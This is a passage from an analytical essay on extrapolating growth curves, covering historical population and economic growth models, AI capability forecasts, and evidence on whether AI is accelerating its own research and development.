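Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which has the same r and runs alongside it in the distant past. Dividing one formula by the other gives a simple result: the logistic curve is always below the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. With a ceiling of 1,000, the two continue like this:

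| Doubling times of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 222 | 182 | 18% |
| 2 | 444 | 308 | 31% |
| 3 | 889 | 471 | 47% |
| 4 | 1,778 | 640 | 64% |
| 6 | 7,111 | 877 | 88% |

Few of the measurements in this debate are precise enough to reveal a 10% gap. METR's confidence interval for o3's time horizon, for example, runs from 39% below the estimate to 66% above it. The gap is even harder to see in practice because analysts don't know the matching exponential in advance. They have to fit an exponential to the same points, and a slightly lower growth rate removes most of the gap. The slowdown is no easier to spot, since at 10% of the ceiling a doubling time that began at seven months has lengthened only to 7.8 months.

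Whether we expect exponential growth or an S-curve, we can't tell from the curve so far if the ceiling is ten times the present level or a million times. Every exponential ends eventually, but that fact is almost useless for predicting when. To predict that, we need to know the ceiling from some other source. We do know it for internet users, since there can't be more of them than there are people.

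### Infinity in November 2026

Human population provides the most famous test of a hyperbola. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. Biologists often used the logistic curve for animal populations, because crowded animals compete for food, and it had worked well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got:

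N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically the hyperbola in the table above, and the 24 estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7%. The predicted date seemed to become more precise as the data improved. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

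The exact day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the population researcher Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the formula makes definite predictions for the years in between, and we can compare them with what happened:

| Date | Formula | World population |
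|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| November 12, 2026 | 62 trillion | about 8.3 billion |
| November 13, 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For decades the 1960 forecast did well. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that conventional forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly came out too low and that the 1960 paper's hyperbola did better. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

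By then the growth the formula described had been over for 30 years. According to Statistics Times' *World population*, the growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The formula requires a rate of 3.7% by 2000, but DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the actual rate at about 1.2%. Because the population had been above the curve, the curve took decades to catch up. This is probably why TechSpot dates the end of the close fit to the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, puts it around 1993. Anyone who checked only the population totals would have trusted the model long after the growth rate stopped rising as the formula requires.

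For most of history, a better way to grow wheat meant more surviving children, and more people meant more new ideas. This mechanism failed because people had fewer children. From the 1960s, birth rates fell in much of the world even as incomes rose, and by the 1980s, couples in developed countries were having too few children to replace themselves. The world's population took 47 years to double from two to four billion and 48 years to double again, according to Global Issues' *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). Our World in Data (2022) notes that the world has added a billion people about every 12 years since 1975, which is roughly linear growth. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The population curve may therefore end up S-shaped because of falling birth rates, not famine or lack of space.

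Luis Rocha, who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its forecast was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, the forecast's larger point was that predictions from past data fail for systems that regulate themselves. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Nobody built it, but the birth rate has since fallen by about half, as Shendruk points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026).

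### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson avoids infinity by replacing the hyperbola with a sequence of exponentials, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted them to estimates of world economic output over two million years, and put the growth of animal brains in front for comparison. This is the version he prefers:

| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up |
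|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times |

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy. Fast-growing sectors almost always slow when they reach the limits of the economy around them. Very rarely, one transforms the other sectors, and the whole economy then grows at that sector's pace. Science may have been such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

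If the next transition brings a speed-up like one of the last three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thinks this could happen within a century. The narrow range is misleading, because it comes from only three ratios. One of them compares brains with economic output, which Hanson concedes are not directly comparable. The brain figure is also uncertain. He derived it from the body size of the largest animals, which doubled every 70 million years, and their relative brain size, which doubled every 50 million. The result is less than half as fast as Moravec's estimate of one doubling every 15 million years.

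Hanson also tried simply adding four exponentials together. This fits almost as well as his preferred version, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but the next doubling time could be anything from less than three weeks to four years. Recent growth fits the simpler version better. In that version, industrial output doubles every 15 years. In the preferred version, the doubling time should by now be shrinking toward 6.3 years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

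Both versions fit far better than Hanson's best hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. They also have more adjustable numbers, which would improve any fit. A model with separate modes allows for long periods of steady growth like the present one, which is the strongest point in its favor, but it can explain a new mode only after that mode has arrived.

### Roodman's model

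David Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth model, so that a plague or an invention affects all later growth. He fitted this version, which he described for Open Philanthropy, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran thousands of simulated histories. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a very good fit. But the timing of takeoff depended heavily on chance. In a sample of 20 simulated histories, one economy took off by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000.

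When Roodman started the simulations from 2019, output reached infinity in practically all of them, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that adding chance would make infinity merely possible. He does not expect infinite output, and concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

The range of 16 years holds only if the model is right, and Roodman's own test suggests that it isn't quite. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulations, and the four figures since 1990 were all low, whereas the errors should have fallen evenly on both sides. The high figures suggest, as Hanson would expect, that industry was a real break with the past, and the recent low ones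 cast doubt on the 2047 prediction. Roodman's fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with 3.7% a year when output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

The doubling times listed in *Hyperbolic growth* show the same pattern. Growth accelerated over the long record but stopped accelerating about half a century ago. World output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

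### How good the ancient figures are

Nobody measured world output in the Bronze Age, so researchers estimate it by multiplying the population by a subsistence income, since most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, is 4 million people at $400 a year each. Ancient output figures therefore mostly reflect population estimates, and their fit to a hyperbola doesn't independently confirm von Foerster's fit to population.

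The population figures are rough too. China and Rome took censuses, but for most times and places historians have only scattered evidence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many of these models use, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." According to TechSpot, some early estimates also depend on assumptions about technology and land use. If a researcher assumes that better tools supported more people, a later study that uses those estimates will find that population and technology rose together.

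Such errors matter more for growth rates than for totals. Suppose that, according to the best estimates, output doubled between the years 0 and 1000. If the estimate for the year 0 is twice the true figure, output actually doubled twice, once every 500 years. If the estimate is half the true figure, output didn't grow at all. Either error would be hard to see on a chart that covers many powers of ten.

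A commenter who had modeled these data argues in a debate titled *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that if a model's error is left unspecified, any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error can absorb any difference. A fit is evidence only if the modeler has first said how large the errors should be and whether one error affects the next. Roodman did this and found that his model was missing something. The modern data, which are far more reliable, weaken the case for a hyperbola. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations population figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth rate that the economist Michael Kremer had found in data spanning a million years.

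### How forecasts of AI have fared

AI forecasters have a shorter record but better data. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the longest time horizon AI models would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours. The forecast gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

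Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not take the number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

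METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, which is at the upper edge of Cotra's first range and well below her second guess. Her first forecast was too low and her second seems too high, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and newer models may do better.

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing which part of the record to extend. Starting from five hours at the beginning of 2026, METR's published doubling times give these horizons a year later:

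| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

All three are exponentials fitted to the same organization's data, and their predictions differ fivefold after one year. The middle prediction came closest, but in January nobody had a good reason to prefer it.

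The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters had underestimated AI. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) about AI progress up to 2025. The experts gave AI about a 21% chance of reaching the score it did on a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the superforecasters gave it 9%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 2%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

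Earlier forecasts erred in the other direction, so these results don't mean that people should always predict faster progress. Good thought in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and Kurzweil expected that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as the brain has. Naam's figures show that success on OpenAI's own delegated work grew more slowly in 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. People have recently tended to underestimate test scores and to overestimate how soon high scores would lead to dependable work. The second error is harder to correct by fitting a better curve to the scores.

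### How far ahead to extrapolate

Extrapolation of a growth curve should be measured in doublings, not calendar time. Von Foerster and colleagues thought they were extrapolating only a little, because doomsday, when their formula makes the population infinite, was just 4% further along the calendar than their last data point. But by the same formula, the population had doubled fewer than five times since the time of Christ, and it would have to double infinitely many more times to reach doomsday. The next doubling after 1958 was due around 1993, and the population reached that size slightly early. Their curve held for one more doubling, which is roughly as far as a record of five doublings might justify extrapolating.

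Counting doublings makes sense because a trend usually ends when something has grown or shrunk too far for the old rule to apply, and seldom because a certain number of years have passed. For example, transistors became so small that they leaked current, and families became prosperous enough to want fewer children.

METR's time horizons have doubled more than nine times since GPT-4. Predicting one or two more doublings is a modest extrapolation. They would raise the horizon from 40 hours to 80 or 160 hours, in about four to seven months at the recent pace. Ten more doublings would take three years and raise it to about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. By then, the cost of the largest training runs would have risen about 43-fold at its past growth rate. If companies could not find the money, the trend would continue only if algorithms improved much faster. Forecasting a year or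 so ahead is reasonable if the forecast allows for a several-fold error. Beyond about two years, evidence about money, chips and research matters more than the fitted curve.

A less ambitious forecast can extend further into the future. To overtake people at a particular task, machines only need to perform above a certain level. An exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling will all pass that level, but at different dates. Runaway growth, however, requires the doubling time to keep shrinking with each doubling, which no finite record can establish.

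Knowing the mechanism behind a growth curve could establish, at least for a while, that the growth will continue. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that slower population growth prevented von Foerster's singularity, because greater wealth stopped producing ever more people, and so ever more inventors. Alexander suggests that AI could restore that link by turning money into researchers. If this began to happen on a large scale, growth could speed up sharply, and a curve fitted to earlier years would not predict the change.

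## Whether AI now speeds up its own improvement

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and find errors in the next models. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Two economists explain in a note for METR that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people.

A self-improvement loop can run for a long time without speeding up, as Naam argued about Intel. Whether AI's loop speeds up depends on how much research each improvement makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

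### A model of the loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In a simple form it is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability.
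- R is research effort.
- λ is how much extra effort helps. At 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- c is a constant.

Suppose people do all the research, and λ and β both equal 1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate halves unless the company doubles its research effort. Many industries have similarly had to increase their research effort to keep up the pace. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held because chip companies kept hiring more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can even speed up while each improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share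 their results.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI researcher, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, so acceleration requires returns above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, two different values of β give:

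| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

If AI does all the research, the five doublings take less than three years with β at 0.5 and more than eleven years with β at 1.5. In the first case, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. An explosion follows only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, whereas I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

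Even with β at 0.5, real research could not follow the formula for long. The ninth doubling would take about three weeks, and developers have to train a model before it can help with the next one. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential if rounds did not get shorter. If each round took three months, capability might double in the first, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third, and still be finite at every date.

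### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop could sustain acceleration if a company added no more staff or chips. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts returns to research at about 1. They measure capability on Epoch's index, where each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly, the 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

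Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research effort by 15%. Nobody has measured this effect directly, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, a little under 60% of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold gain.

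The true figure may be much lower. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and research needs computing power for experiments, which a better model doesn't supply. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. If Epoch's index rose by 16.6 points in that year, the estimated value rose by less than 3% per point, about a sixth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Ramez Naam similarly estimated in September 2026 that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak.

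But Cunningham and colleagues also cite another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year across every stage of training, which gives the opposite answer. If research effort triples each year, this estimate implies returns to research of about 2. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and a loop that delivers 9% has already passed it. The benefit of each point is probably rising, too. The improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

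With reasonable inputs, the estimated strength of the loop therefore ranges from a tenth of what is required to slightly more than enough. In the METR note, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

The simple model assumes that more AI researchers can do more research on the same chips. They might instead spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

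In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. If it is below 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could do only a limited amount of research on a fixed number of chips. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

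The two versions of the model give opposite results. The first compares computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. As computing became much cheaper, companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would mean there is no bottleneck. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grew, such experiments became more expensive even though computing got cheaper, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

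Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for the computing power used in research. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using one ratio throughout fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second version needs to vary. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

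Computing power appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and the number of chips assigned to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had experiments waiting, though we can't tell how much those experiments added to progress.

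### Loops through money and hardware

A company whose models improve can also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of feedback in a model of the whole economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

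In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, the economy reached a singularity (infinite growth) within six years when AI did all software research and 5% of the research tasks in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

Loops that are too weak on their own can therefore sustain acceleration together. If the software loop has a little under 60% of the necessary strength, as Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply, then revenue, chips and data would have to supply the rest. But these loops are slower. Companies have to earn money from a new model before they can spend it on data centers, and the growth of spending on chips will probably slow within a few years. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, so it can't be used to predict when a singularity would happen.

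### Accelerations that run out

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI improves one until it needs almost no computing power, total efficiency almost doubles, but further gains then depend on improving the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

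Because gains from optimizing code are easy to check, models might improve rapidly at this work without becoming much better at planning research or at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system could discover a training method that improves models more generally.

Fast progress is also not enough to identify a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, which gives a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of models to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and money and people can produce rapid progress even while it is below 1. Companies learn from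 one another, so the whole industry could pass the threshold even if no single company would on its own.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on how its researchers use AI agents. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Active experimenters were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

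These numbers measure how much work the agents do, but not how much it contributes to progress. OpenAI's supply of chips also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and it doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as these figures. Its researchers do seem to need less help from one another. Some teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

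Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has similar figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code should still make researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before and the usual economic assumptions hold. Others at METR disagree.

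Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a more open-ended project, AI agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

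Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude then compared the two choices, with access to how the work had turned out. It rated the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

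### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Better evidence would show whether the models themselves now improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to find out. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

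By one estimate, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the estimate was 1.7 until METR included more unreleased models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

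Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier growth, which would exaggerate the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to score.

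METR is much less certain about the cause and had no decisive evidence for it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, in which case Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the speed-up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that some put it as high as 12-fold in informal polls, though METR gave these polls little weight. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on its own.

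The latest acceleration may have other causes. METR is confident that training runs did not simply start growing faster, but thinks that factors unrelated to AI contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, a new technique that would have raised scores without any feedback loop. Reasoning models appeared during METR's earlier period, so they do not explain the latest change, but another new technique might. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

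Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. AI could have doubled the pace once without raising it further. Progress would then stay at the higher pace only as long as the company kept adding chips and staff. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace even without those additions. METR's comparison of two periods cannot show whether this is happening. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so another year of data should be informative.

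### The case for expecting an explosion

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers warned in a paper from the University of Cambridge that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the researchers think such an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. A single company might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

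One figure comes from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By a simple calculation, if AI does 26% of the work and people spend all their time on the other 74%, they finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up is 2 times if AI does half the work, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. Most of the gain comes as AI's share nears 100%, so a modest speed-up today is compatible with a very large one later. For the same reason, even a small amount of work that AI cannot do would limit the overall speed-up.

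Anthropic argues that this remainder matters less than people think. Major new ideas in AI come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this. Even if models never learned to choose good research questions, people could focus on that and direct far more work than before. This is a good argument for faster research but a weaker one for an intelligence explosion, because a fixed number of people choosing questions would eventually limit progress.

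In May 2026, Clark, who co-wrote the Cambridge paper, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. These forecasts concern different events, and the METR study came before the acceleration at Anthropic.

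### Friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects models to play a central part in their own development without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that each round of self-improvement loses some of the benefit, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

Part of the loss occurs because agents do well only on narrow tasks. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but developers have to improve many abilities at once without damaging any. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He recalls similar excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, but AutoML never changed his own work as a researcher.

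Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can usefully direct three or four at once, and a few people can direct 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Finally, people in a company compete for its chips, and managers will still decide who gets them.

OpenAI's figures support Lambert on the first of these limits, since its heaviest users spend more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher. Most people there evidently haven't found a use for that many agents. But the agents also start other agents, so people don't have to think of every task. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and a single doubling of the pace at Anthropic fits that forecast. A second doubling without a matching increase in chips and staff would be hard to reconcile with linear progress.

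In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet describes science as improving itself, because its discoveries include computers and other tools that help scientists make more. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first, and that mathematics in 2017 was not advancing much faster than in 1920. He argues that this happens because researchers make the easy discoveries first, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

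Chollet's assessment of progress depends on opinion, as any list of great discoveries does. But if it is right, ideas get harder to find quickly enough to cancel out exponential growth in effort, which is a reason to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. AI research, however, can add researchers much faster than other sciences can. A discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, and educating one takes more than twenty years. A more efficient algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips almost immediately. So although the history of science is good evidence of how hard ideas are to find, we can learn little from it about what happens when discoveries directly increase the number of researchers.

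AI has settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics within a few months, so the field no longer advances at the steady pace Chollet described. This shows that a field can speed up abruptly when a new kind of researcher arrives. But most of those theorems don't improve the models that proved them, so the proofs are not evidence that AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

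## Whether human intelligence is near a limit

If human intelligence is already close to the best possible, machines cannot go far beyond it, however strong the feedback in AI research becomes. The trajectory argument therefore depends on much greater intelligence being possible. To judge whether it is, we can ask what limits the brain and whether computers face the same limits.

### What holds the brain back

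Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that wiring is the most serious restriction. Connecting every unit in a network of U units to every other takes U × (U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 100 units need 9,900. No growing brain could sustain that increase, and in larger brains each neuron communicates directly with a smaller share of the others. Even so, the white matter, which contains the long fibers between regions, takes up 9% of the brain in the smallest monkeys and about 35% in people. It would take up half in a primate with a 3,000-cubic-centimeter brain, about twice the size of ours.

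Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibers. The fastest fibers carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Thicker, better insulated fibers are faster, but they take up more space, which pushes brain regions farther apart. Folding the cortex brings regions closer together, but in a brain larger than about 2,800 cubic centimeters, the folds would leave less and less room for fibers to get in and out.

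Hofman calculates that a primate brain built on the present plan would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimeters. Beyond that size the cortex would crowd out the rest of the brain, and at about 8,750 cubic centimeters it would leave no room for anything else. A 1995 model that Hofman cites puts the human brain 20% to 30% below its optimum. Hofman concludes that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. Both models extrapolate well beyond any living primate, and they describe processing capacity, which is only a proxy for intelligence. But if they are roughly right, evolution could not have made us much more intelligent without a different kind of brain.

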